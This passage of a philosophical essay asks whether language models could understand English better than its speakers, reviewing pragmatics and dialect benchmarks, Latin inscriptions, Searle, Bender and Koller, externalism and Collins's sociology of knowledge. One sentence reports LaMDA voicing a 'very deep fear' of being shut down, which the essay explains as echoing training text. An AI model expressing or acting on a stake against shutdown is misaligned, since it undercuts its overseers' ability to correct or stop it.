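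Cunningham allows for some exceptions, such as "Buffalo buffalo Buffalo buffalo buffalo buffalo Buffalo buffalo". By the ordinary rules of English, this means that bison from Buffalo that other Buffalo bison bully also bully Buffalo bison. Hardly anyone would work this out without help, but a model that had learned the rules from ordinary sentences might. He considers such cases too rare to matter.

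So step 3 is true if "its speakers" means the speakers as a body, and false if it means each of them.

### Irony, hints and jokes

Human performance is less of a limit when a system is working out what a speaker meant. What a woman meant by a joke depends on her intention, and her whole audience can miss it. A system could therefore interpret the joke correctly when every other listener got it wrong, even though it was in plain English.

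In *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa conclude that GPT-4 does outperform humans in pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people convey. They wrote 20 short dialogues in which somebody breaks one of Grice's rules of conversation, such as being relevant, or implies something through word choice. To illustrate the idea, they describe a man at a party who says "Hello, my name is Stefano" and gets the reply "Mine isn't". They asked five language models and 147 people to interpret each dialogue, and marked the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.80 and the best human 4.55. A group of 71 students, mostly Serbian and all with advanced English, averaged 2.80, and 76 native speakers in the United States averaged 2.34.

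These human scores are hard to believe. On the researchers' scale, a 3 means that someone understood the literal meaning well but did not address what was implied. Adult Americans usually understand the literal meaning of a few lines of English, so it seems more likely that many of them wrote very little than that they misunderstood. A 5 required identifying what had gone wrong in the conversation, but nobody had told the participants this, and someone who got the joke might not have thought to explain it, whereas GPT-4 tends to explain everything. Bojić and colleagues attribute the gap between the two human groups to differences in age, education, motivation and testing conditions, which suggests that the test measured these as well as understanding. They also didn't reset the models' chat history between dialogues, so a model could use earlier dialogues to detect that each one contained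 a trap, though people could notice this too. Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs* (2025) called it "daring and presumptuous" even to ask the question, but did not discuss the method.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of short answers. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) used dialogue from a Chinese sitcom, and GPT-4 scored 94.0% against 93.1% for people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dolan (2024) reports another study in which GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding indirect requests but struggled to recognise a faux pas. Irony has been harder for some models. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse than people with a standard prompt but matched them when the prompt drew on a theory of implied meaning such as Grice's.

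More recent tests show that models' scores depend heavily on the material. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models questions in English and Mandarin, some about short scenarios written for the test and others about existing dialogue, including scenes from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 97% on the English scenarios and 86% on the English dialogue. It answered almost all the irony questions correctly in both, but while it chose the right punchline for every joke written for the test, it did so for only 78% of those from *The Big Bang Theory*. Meta's Llama 3.3 chose the right punchline for 10% of the Chinese sitcom jokes, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. The models were more likely to take remarks literally than the native speakers who took the sitcom part. The researchers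 had switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models may be capable of more.

The errors can also go the other way. In Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. Some models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 hard questions of this type, people agreed with the answer key 88% of the time, while OpenAI's o3, the best model, did so 67% of the time and GPT-5 62%. (The introduction to the paper gives a higher figure of 76% for the best model.)

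This gap results partly from how Arai and Ren built the test. They kept a question only if at least four out of five people agreed on the answer, and they used that answer as the key. If the human score comes from these same people, as it seems to, it could not have been lower than 80%. They also chose the hard questions partly because models and people had disagreed about them. The test therefore shows that models differ from people on these questions, but it couldn't show a model understanding a hint that most people had missed. A test could show that only if its key came from the person who gave the hint.

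### Dialects and smaller languages

A system may do better than most speakers of standard English and still know a dialect much less well than its speakers do. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether models could define words from the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. On average they got 4% right, and the best model got 6%. The same models defined English words correctly 87% of the time.

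Varieties of English cause smaller but similar problems. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), researchers took BoolQ questions that models had answered correctly and rewrote them in other varieties of English. Accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points for Singaporean and African American English. Some of the drop may be unrelated to dialect, because a model that had guessed correctly the first time could guess wrongly the second. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even strong models often could not tell whether a user was speaking, for example, Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English. Such mistakes can affect meaning as well as style. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerians sometimes signal sarcasm by switching from standard English into Pidgin, and existing tests of sarcasm do not cover this.

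One likely reason for these failures is that a model can benefit from people's specialised knowledge only when they write it down. Dialect speakers often speak their dialect but write in the standard language, so a model that has read everything they wrote may have seen little of their dialect.

The amount of text is not the only factor. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) compared people with three models on simple questions in 12 languages. One example is, if John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, did Mary deceive Lucy? People scored between 94% and 98% in every language. The models did significantly worse, except for GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, which were level with native speakers. GPT-4o scored 92% in Catalan but 82% in English, which has far more speakers.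 In Japanese, all three models scored between 51% and 59%, not much better than guessing yes or no. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023), which used an earlier English version of the test, found that GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, while 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes.

These three models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may now match ordinary speakers on questions this easy, but they could hardly do better, because speakers get nearly everything right.

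### Languages that nobody speaks any more

Ancient Latin has no living native speakers for an AI system to outperform. Everyone who reads it today learned it from books and inscriptions, as a model does, and even the most expert readers can all be wrong about a word. Aeneas, an AI system introduced in 2025, is intended to help historians with Latin inscriptions, many of which are damaged or have a date or origin that is hard to determine.

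Suppose a rare word survives on a single Roman tombstone, and every scholar takes it to mean a kind of priest. A system compares the stone with thousands of others and predicts that the word means a kind of baker. Archaeologists then dig up a second stone that shows a man described by the same word selling bread. The system was right and the scholars were wrong, so it understood the word better than anyone alive. But the Romans who used the word already knew that it meant a kind of baker. Their usage fixed its meaning, and the system was right because it agreed with them.

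Ancient texts also make it possible to test a system without relying on majority voting for the correct answers. Researchers can hide some letters of an undamaged inscription and see whether the system restores them. The correct answer is what the stonecutter carved, regardless of what modern scholars would guess, so the system can score higher than all of those scholars.

Even a perfect record of everything that survives might not be enough. If the second stone had never been found, and "priest" and "baker" had fitted the first equally well, neither the scholars nor the system could have determined which was right, though any child in the man's town could have.

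## Whether machines understand language at all

Any Roman child who bought bread from the man on the tombstone understood the word for his trade. A system that worked out the word's meaning by comparing thousands of inscriptions might also understand it, or might only produce the right output. Whether steps 1 to 4 hold does not depend on which is true. But a system that understood no English could hardly understand it better than English speakers do, and some philosophers and linguists think that no language model understands English.

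Whether a model's words mean anything is a separate question from whether the model understands them. For example, a photocopy of a will has the same meaning as the original, although the photocopier understands nothing.

### The room and the octopus

The best-known argument against machine understanding is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass him stories in Chinese and questions about them. He uses an English rule book to choose which characters to send back, going only by the shapes of the characters he receives. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he has no idea what the characters mean. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their form alone, which Searle calls syntax. He concludes that it doesn't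 understand their meaning, or semantics, however good its answers are.

Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of a system, as a nerve cell is only one part of a brain. The whole room, with its rule book and stacks of paper, might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a rule book good enough for ordinary conversation would be so vast that nobody knows what it would be like to hold it in memory, and his reports in English might not cover everything going on in his head.

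Gubelmann, in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, objects instead that the rule book is rigid. If Searle received a character that the book did not list, he would have nothing to send back. Early AI programs did follow rules that people had written, but a language model learns from examples and can handle sentences that no programmer foresaw. This difference is real, though it doesn't seem to help the man in the room understand Chinese. After training, a model's output comes from arithmetic on its weights, which a person with enough time could do by following a rule book. In 1990, Searle similarly imagined a gymnasium full of English speakers who together do the work of a neural network, though none of them understands Chinese. But this example is again about the individual people, and the critics were asking whether the whole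 system understands.

Searle held that understanding requires causal powers equal to those of a brain, though he admitted that nobody knows how brains produce it. Gubelmann replies that we don't judge understanding this way. An examiner tests students' Chinese without scanning their brains, and a student with a very unusual brain who passed would still get her certificate. Searle could answer that the exam is reliable only because the examiner can assume the candidates are human. Passing an exam can be good evidence of understanding without being what understanding consists in. The dispute about machines is largely about whether understanding involves anything beyond the abilities the exam tests.

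In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller claim that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", and they try to describe a test that such a system would have to fail. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to get across with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains the expressions but not the things people use them to talk about.

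In Bender and Koller's example, as Gubelmann retells it, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus discovers the cable and studies the patterns in the signals. When it knows them well enough, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. For a while A notices nothing. Then an angry bear chases her, and she grabs a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus will give itself away at this point, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with any bears or sticks.

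Gubelmann adds two more islanders. C lives among hundreds of angry bears, keeps them off every day with a few sticks, and telegraphs her methods to D in detail. An octopus that had also listened to this line could give A excellent advice without ever having met a bear. Gubelmann thinks he could answer any other example by adding text about its subject. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus would only be passing on C's advice and still wouldn't know what a bear is. That may be true, but then the bear attack no longer distinguishes the octopus from someone who understands, and their argument rests on the same intuition as Searle's.

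The premise that text contains only form is also open to some doubt. Durt, Froese and Fuchs do not think that models understand anything, but in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* they point out that it would be surprising if a system could recombine pure form into text that makes new and relevant sense. They think models can produce such text because the patterns in a body of text are traces of how people use words, and carry part of the words' meaning. An argument about systems trained only on form also needs a further premise before it applies to the many models that learn from images and sound as well.

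### Intentions and the word "bat"

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the more radical argument mentioned at the start, that a language model's words mean nothing at all. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models cannot have intentions of the right kind. Giving a model a camera would not answer this argument.

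To support the first premise, they describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners assume she is talking about that. Most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant when she said it, even though her listeners had every reason to interpret it differently.

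This shows that an intention can settle which of a word's two existing meanings applies. Hattangadi and Schoubye need the stronger claim that without any intention the word would have no meaning. They reason that a string of letters could belong to any of infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect each use of it with one of them. "There is something in the boot" may be about a shoe in Canadian English and about a car in British English, and they think that only the speaker's intention can settle which variety she is speaking. However, she can't intend to talk about a car if she has no reason to think that her Canadian listeners could realise this.

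The intentions don't have to be conscious. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she means the animal because the first concept is what leads her to speak. They give several reasons to think a model has nothing comparable. Software splits text into tokens by how often strings of characters occur, regardless of whether the strings mean anything. The token for "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. And since the same kind of network can also learn from proteins or brain scans, they say, it can't distinguish numbers that stand for English from numbers that stand for the brain activity of a fish.

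The claim about "bat" is misleading. As Gubelmann explains with the word "bank", a model of this type starts with one vector, or list of numbers, that mixes all the word's senses. Later layers combine this vector with information from the surrounding words, and the result emphasises the sense that fits. When a model predicts what comes after "the bat flapped its", its internal state differs from what it would be in a sentence about cricket, and this difference affects the prediction. That is at least similar to having two concepts, one of which leads to the output. The point about tokens is not decisive either, because people who read English start from letters, most of which have no meaning of their own.

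Hattangadi and Schoubye can reply that any set of vectors, however finely it separates the two senses, still allows infinitely many interpretations, but the same is true of any set of nerve cells. Kripke's sceptic raised this difficulty about people, and Boghossian pointed out that it affects thoughts as much as words. Sita's concept of a bat must get its meaning from something, perhaps her dealings with bats or her place among English speakers. The question is then whether a model could get meaning from a similar source.

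They also have to explain why the outputs seem to make sense. Suppose an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that happens to spell "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita might read the trail and think of an animal, but if pressed she would agree that the ant has not told her anything. Hattangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she gives the trail *ersatz* meaning. They think people give the same kind of meaning to a chatbot's answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the answer, choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something, and often learn something.

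Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, by contrast, think a model's outputs may get real meaning from the text it learned from, somewhat as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* still means what Carson meant. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that a model, unlike a photocopier, produces new sentences that no author intended. They also imagine that the people who wrote the training text had spoken English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the text had been the same, training would have produced the same weights, and the model would have given the same outputs. They conclude that the outputs depend on the patterns, not on what the words mean.

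This conclusion seems right, but it doesn't follow that the outputs mean nothing. Oscar and his double on Twin Earth would also have said the same sentences for the same internal reasons, and nobody infers from this that "water" was meaningless on both planets. Perhaps the outputs of two internally alike models can also differ in meaning.

### Meaning from relations between words

Another way to resist the sceptics is to deny that a word's meaning has to involve anything outside the system that uses it. According to Hattangadi and Schoubye, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) do this by drawing on conceptual-role semantics, the view that a word's meaning lies in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts and guides reasoning. A model can learn many of these relations from text, without encountering the things the text is about.

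The vectors inside a model do capture some of them. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and in a well-known result that Gubelmann cites, simple arithmetic on the vectors produced a sensible answer:

**king** − **male** + **female** ≈ **queen**

Suppose, for example, that each vector had only two numbers, one for royalty and one for femaleness, and that "king" was (9, 1), "male" was (0, 1) and "female" was (0, 9). Subtracting "male" from "king" and adding "female" would give (9, 9), a natural place for "queen". Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers seldom correspond to anything people have a name for.

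The theory works best for logical words. On this view, meaning *and* by "and" is being disposed to reason in two ways. From "it is raining" and "it is cold", you conclude "it is raining and it is cold", and from the longer sentence you conclude each of the shorter ones. A model that reliably does the same would also mean *and*, without our having to identify an object the word stands for.

Hattangadi and Schoubye object that many things have this structure without meaning anything. An AND gate, for example, is an electrical circuit that gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. It fits the pattern, but its output doesn't mean that two things are true. The rules for "and" describe its meaning only if it joins things that can be true or false, and according to Hattangadi and Schoubye, a model's sentences can't be either.

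A defender of Piantadosi and Hill could answer that their view doesn't depend on "and" alone. The circuit has a single relation, which could fit almost anything with two states, but English has tens of thousands of words, and the relations among them are very hard to match with anything except the subjects English speakers talk about. A richer structure does rule out more interpretations, but not all of them. In 1750, the relations among Oscar's concepts fit XYZ as well as they fit H₂O, and Putnam's concepts of elms and beeches had the same relations to everything else he knew. At most, then, relations between concepts give part of the meaning of words like "water" and "elm". They give much more of the meaning of "bachelor", which consists mostly of its connections with "man", "marry" and "widower".

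### Borrowing words from other people

Externalists such as Putnam and Burge explained how people can talk about things they know almost nothing about, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this account to language models. Hattangadi and Schoubye, who disagree with them, give a version of their main example. A student called Lucy has never heard of Peano, an Italian mathematician. She reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still a claim about Peano. She refers to him because she picked up his name from people who were using it for him, even though she has never had contact with him and her only belief about him is mistaken.

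Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's words can refer in the same way. Bender and Koller treated the training text as mere form, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that its words are "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". They think this history is enough to connect the model's "Peano" with Peano, as long as the model belongs to the linguistic community.

Saul Kripke, whose work did much to establish externalism, thought that borrowing a name also requires intending to use it as the people you got it from did. If you hear about Napoleon and decide to name your pet aardvark "Napoleon", you have picked up the name from other people but are not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since many people couldn't put it into words. It might amount to a general intention to talk as others do. They admit that they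 have no clear argument that a model can have even this intention, but they see none against it either.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and drop the requirement of an intention. They begin with the story of Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application after a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know why "550" should mean anything about her. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 artificial neurons, with about 150,000 weighted connections between them, but none of this arithmetic obviously relates to credit. The bank then tells her that the developers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. With other training data, the same network might have ended up predicting which films people would like.

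Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories contain requirements that suit only humans, and that we should remove these before applying the theories to machines. According to Hattangadi and Schoubye, the resulting principle is that a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training. The model's "Peano" would then refer to Peano if he was the main source of what the training text says under that name, even if most of that information was wrong.

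Hattangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of men share. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of the text's information about people called Muhammad, then a system that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. That would be absurd, but they again ignore what the later layers do with context. A model can distinguish the boxer from the bank's customer much as it distinguishes the two kinds of bat. The principle would have to specify the source of the information active on that occasion, which seems a modest amendment.

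Their more serious worry is that effects do not generally represent their causes. The sun causes sunburn, but sunburn is not about the sun. A defender can reply that training changed SmartCredit's weights whenever its scores were too far from the assessors', and that nothing comparable happens with sunburn. But this only makes it plausible that the score is about credit. Whether a system that has never borrowed money *understands* "credit" is a separate question. Externalism widens the gap between referring and understanding, because it allows someone as ignorant as Lucy to refer successfully. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are completely right, a model might produce meaningful words without understanding them, as the photocopier does.

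### Three readings of Wittgenstein

Even philosophers who think that meaning lies in use disagree about machines that have learned so much about how people use words. Gubelmann and Durt et al. both quote §43 of the *Philosophical Investigations* but reach opposite conclusions.

Gubelmann treats understanding a language as a skill and sets two conditions for having it. First, the system must perform genuinely linguistic tasks about as well as people do. Translating a sentence is such a task because a translation has to be *correct*, a requirement Gubelmann takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. An ape that presses a button marked "banana" to get a banana is not performing a linguistic task, since we can define success without mentioning language. Second, the system must be flexible enough to handle new texts and new tasks with little extra training. Otherwise we would suspect that it had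 memorized its answers or was relying on crude shortcuts. Gubelmann does not require the system to have feelings, because we conclude that someone knows what "pain" means if she uses the word in the right situations.

Based on test results from December 2022, Gubelmann thought models were close to meeting these conditions but had not met them. BERT, an influential Google model, gave almost the same completions for "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and needed extra training for each new task. The leading models of 2026 switch between translating, joking and programming within a single conversation, so by his standard they probably understand English, but not the dialect of Mainz.

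Davidson would have objected that understanding makes sense only as part of a whole mind, with beliefs and desires. Gubelmann answers with the example of a dog that fetches its favourite toy when told to. We say that the dog understood, without assuming it has everything Davidson thought a mind must have. But the dog does want the toy, so the example gives little support to the claim that a system without desires can understand. Gubelmann's better reply is that children could never learn a first language if they had to acquire all these abilities at once.

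Durt and colleagues accept that text reflects use, but they stress how much it leaves out. People use words while cooking, arguing and comforting each other, and most of the world's languages have no written form. They compare a language to a glove shaped by the movements of many hands. Each speaker puts a living hand into it, and the glove both guides and limits what the hand can do. A model, in their comparison, is an empty glove moved by electronics. They mention a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's model LaMDA was sentient, after it produced a sentence about its "very deep fear" of being shut down. A computer afraid of being shut down has been a cliché since the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so patterns in the training text explain the sentence even if the model feels no fear.

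They argue that shared patterns of language explain what models do, so we have no need to suppose that models also understand, but they do not offer a test for understanding. They concede that much human talk is just as mechanical, which weakens the contrast between people and models. If a model has mastered the patterns, and the patterns carry part of the meaning, it is also unclear why the model should not have part of the understanding. A person blind from birth has never seen an apple, but as Gubelmann notes, it would be strange to say that she cannot understand the word "apple".

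In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) thinks it is a mistake to look for understanding inside the machine. Following the American philosopher Robert Brandom, he treats an assertion as a commitment that others may hold the speaker to. If an engineer says that a bridge is safe, people can ask for her reasons and blame her if it falls down. If a model produces the same sentence, the engineer who relied on it has to answer for it. Fenoglio describes the exchange as one-sided in three respects: only humans enforce the standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output counts for something only if a human takes it up. He thinks understanding requires being a participant in this practice of giving reasons and answering for them. Greater ability would not make a model a participant, though it would make people more likely to forget that it isn't one.

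The third condition does not distinguish machines from people very well. A diary that nobody ever reads has not communicated anything either, but the woman who wrote it certainly understood what she wrote. The accountability condition is more plausible for promises and expert advice than for understanding itself. We hardly hold a three-year-old to account for what he says about bridges, yet he understands a good deal of it. Fenoglio could reply that adults are already drawing the child into the practice of accountability, since they correct him and expect more of him each year. Adults do not treat present models this way, but it seems odd that whether the child understands "bridge" today should depend on what people expect of him later.

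### Looking inside the models

Some recent research examines a model's internal states instead of its answers. In experiments discussed by Fenoglio, Lindsey (2025) added the pattern of activity associated with a known concept to a model's internal processing and asked the model about its own state. Its reports sometimes reflected the added concept, but unreliably and depending on the context. Other researchers trained models to behave in a certain way and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. These findings count to some extent against Hattangadi and Schoubye's claim that nothing in a model plays the role of a concept that leads to speech, and they fit well with Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies in internal relations. They matter less to Mandelkern and Linzen, who think meaning depends mostly on the history of the words. They have no bearing on Searle's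 argument or Fenoglio's. Searle would say that a richer internal structure is still just more symbols. Fenoglio says that no evidence about behaviour or internal mechanisms could show that a system has a place in a practice, because that depends on how the participants stand towards one another.

### What follows for "bachelor"

Suppose a language model writes that "bachelor" covers widowers and that every English speaker has been wrong about this. If Searle is right, the model does not understand the sentence, and if Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence means nothing until somebody reads it. Step 4 then follows for all such systems without steps 1 and 2, because a system that understands nothing cannot understand a language better than its speakers do.

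But this protects English speakers less than it seems to. A metal detector can show a treasure hunter that he was wrong about where the gold was, though it understands nothing about gold. Similarly, people could read the model's output, interpret it in the obvious way, and check it against the record of how they talk. They would find that it was false of "bachelor". But they might find that they had been misreading the head injury sentence, and they would then understand their language better than before, whether or not the model understands it.

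If the externalists are right, the output does have a meaning, because the model's "bachelor" inherits its meaning from English speakers. But then the model's claim is false, for the same reason that Lucy's claim about Peano was false. She could be wrong about Peano only because the name already referred to him, and the model's sentence is about bachelors only because English speakers already use the word for men who have never married. The sentence depends on that usage for its meaning, so it can't show that the usage is mistaken. Gubelmann's account leads to the same conclusion, because a model's answers count as correct only if they fit the practice that the word belongs to.

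However, a model that inherits a word from its speakers could still correct some of their beliefs. A model that inherited "gold" from the ancient Greeks would have a word for the metal, and with enough chemistry it could have corrected Archimedes if he had mistaken a lump of another metal for gold. It might also be right about why people apply a word as they do when their own explanations are wrong, as Burge thought they could be about "sofa".

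On the conceptual-role view, the model's "bachelor" may instead have a meaning of its own. If the word is related to "marry" and "widower" in the model just as it is in English speakers, nothing in those relations would lead the model to produce the surprising claim. If the relations are different enough to produce it, "bachelor" may mean something else in the model, and the claim may be true in the model's language without contradicting English speakers. A model that gave up the claim when speakers corrected it would be misusing the English word, like a child who thinks that any man living alone is a bachelor. If the model kept its own use despite correction, speakers could learn that use as they would a foreign word, but they wouldn't have discovered a mistake about their own word.

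## Whether machines can help to fix what words mean

A chatbot that calls widowers "bachelors" is misusing the English word, as long as English speakers keep using it as they do now. But if enough people copied the chatbot, "bachelor" would come to cover widowers. By step 1, speakers' practice fixes what words mean. The remaining question is whether a machine could take part in that practice.

Machines might affect what a word means only by influencing how people use it, as a popular song or a spelling checker can. Or their own uses of the word might count as English usage, as an immigrant's do once she has learned the language. If chatbots called widowers "bachelors" a billion times and no human ever copied them, most of us would say that the chatbots kept getting the word wrong. If a billion people had used the word this way, its meaning would have changed.

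People understand chatbots and act on what they write, but that may not be enough to give a machine's uses of words the same standing as a person's, since people understand road signs too. People also correct chatbots. If you tell one that a widower is not a bachelor, it will probably use the word properly for the rest of the conversation. A child would remember the correction and follow it when talking to other people, but the chatbot's next user normally gets the same weights as before, unless the developer trains the model on such exchanges.

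Chatbots also correct people's writing, as when someone pastes in an email and asks for improvements. People usually accept the changes because they trust the chatbot, like a dictionary, as a guide to how other people write. It would be different if they needed the chatbot itself to understand them. Ann uses "bachelor" in the way she expects Ben to understand it. If she spends her working day giving instructions to a chatbot, she has a similar reason to choose her words according to how it will respond. This meets half of Lewis's definition of a convention. To meet the other half, the chatbot would need to have beliefs about Ann and prefer to use words as she does.

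Fenoglio requires a participant to answer for what it says. This seems too strict for word meaning, since whole families adopt a toddler's words for grandparents and blankets, even though the toddler can't answer for them. But the family turns the toddler's noise into a word by adopting it, and the same may be true of anything a chatbot contributes.

### Collins's thermometer

The British sociologist Harry Collins thinks that reading everything is not the same as growing up among people. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that knowledge belongs to societies, and that brains mostly extract it from the groups around them. A person's fluency reflects the society she lives in, as a thermometer shows the temperature of the liquid around it. On this view, a speaker who claimed that all of English was wrong about a word would be like a thermometer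 with a false reading. However, a thermometer also slightly warms or cools the liquid, and a large enough one would noticeably change its temperature. Similarly, an AI system with enough influence on how people speak could change what words mean.

Collins divides human socialisation into three stages. At home, a child acquires her native spoken language and moral concepts. At school, she learns to write and meets her first technical ideas. She then learns the specialist language and skills of an occupation through higher education or an apprenticeship. A language model misses the first stage and most of the second. It starts with written text from every group that posts on the internet, including groups that most people would keep away from their children.

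Collins speculates that children learn what truth is when their parents keep calling the same things by the same names. If a rattle were a "rattle" on Monday and a "dog" on Tuesday, the child would never learn to name anything. The internet lacks this consistency, because nearly every claim there has someone who contradicts it. To show that a lack of consciousness is not the problem, he imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet to learn from. He thinks she would not form a stable picture of the world either.

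This argument is more convincing about facts than about words. People online can disagree bitterly about whether vaccines are safe only because nearly all of them use "vaccine" for the same thing. Collins himself says that learning from everyone "works brilliantly" for fluent English, since almost everyone who writes online is fluent. The missing stages matter more for morals and truthfulness, which developers try to add afterwards by having people rate a model's answers and label offensive text. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation. He worries about who decides its content, and that machines may end up socialising us.

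Collins used to be more doubtful that machines could master language itself. According to Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Collins argued in his book *Artifictional Intelligence* that a system could not master a human language just by finding patterns in data, and would have to take part in human society. One of his examples was the cricketer's sentence "I field at short leg", which names a position near the batsman. He used Google Translate to put it into another language and back into English. The sentence kept its meaning through Hindi and Afrikaans, which people speak in places where cricket is popular, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg".

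Collins also pointed to Winograd schemas, questions in which common sense is needed to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" refers to the ladder, but if "long" is changed to "short", "it" refers to the van. He recalled a contest in New York at which the machines did abysmally and which some companies refused to enter. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Machines had already passed some versions, but Collins wanted one with skilled judges who could ask questions at length on any subject.

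Language models have since become good at questions like the one about the ladder, and GPT-4 did about as well as people at recognising hints in a Chinese sitcom. By 2024, Collins had accepted that the new systems embed themselves in human language in a much more human-like way, and he had shifted his criticism to the content of their output.

Baum already doubted that a machine would need to live among people. About a decade before his review, he and two colleagues asked specialists whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many fields, would need a robot body, a virtual body or only text or speech. Most thought that text or speech would probably be enough. Baum suspected they were right but thought the matter hard to settle. These specialists hoped to build such systems, so their opinions are weak evidence, much weaker than what text-trained models have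 done since.

A person can be fluent in a community's language without being a member of the community. After decades of talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, Collins answered questions so well that physicists could not tell him from one of themselves. He had learned their language, but that doesn't mean they would ask him what to call a new kind of signal.

### Before anyone writes it down

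Collins also uses physicists as his main example of people with knowledge that models miss. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the usual design of their detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum. One physicist called the paper "professionally done", but they all chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people seemed to write for the journal and cite one another, and the paper resembled old attacks on the theory of relativity.

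Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. A model has access only to what they write, and when an idea is new, they have written almost nothing about it. The survey did not compare the physicists with any model, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach the same verdict from written clues. Their point about timing is stronger, and it applies to vocabulary. If three physicists start calling a new kind of interference a "hiccup", they may settle over lunch what counts as one. Until the word appears in writing, a text-trained model can neither learn its meaning nor influence it. A model that listened to their conversation could do both, though Collins and Thorne think it would be dangerous to let models learn from speech without the boundaries that expert groups maintain.

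Collins and Thorne also ran a new experiment, based on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025 they asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch, and all 20 said yes. They also received replies from 14 people to whom they had explained the original problem. They excluded two people who gave no reasons and two who disputed the standard solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car after an apocalypse. Anyone who wants a goat should stay with the first box, which has a 2/3 chance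 of containing one.

The contrast is striking, even though the sample of people was tiny and several of the 20 models came from the same company. But it has little to do with the meanings of words, since the models and the people all knew what "goat" meant. The people assumed that the experimenters had some reason for mentioning an apocalypse, so they tried to work out what the experimenters meant by the question.

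Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it online. They would credit the improvement to human writing, not to better reasoning. An old puzzle can hardly refute this explanation, since a model's success could always come from something people have written. New puzzles are a fairer test, and one of them counts against the explanation. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on a version with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. Once it had learned to handle the glass, Collins made the doors opaque again and had the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they do not know how.

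### Where "delve" went

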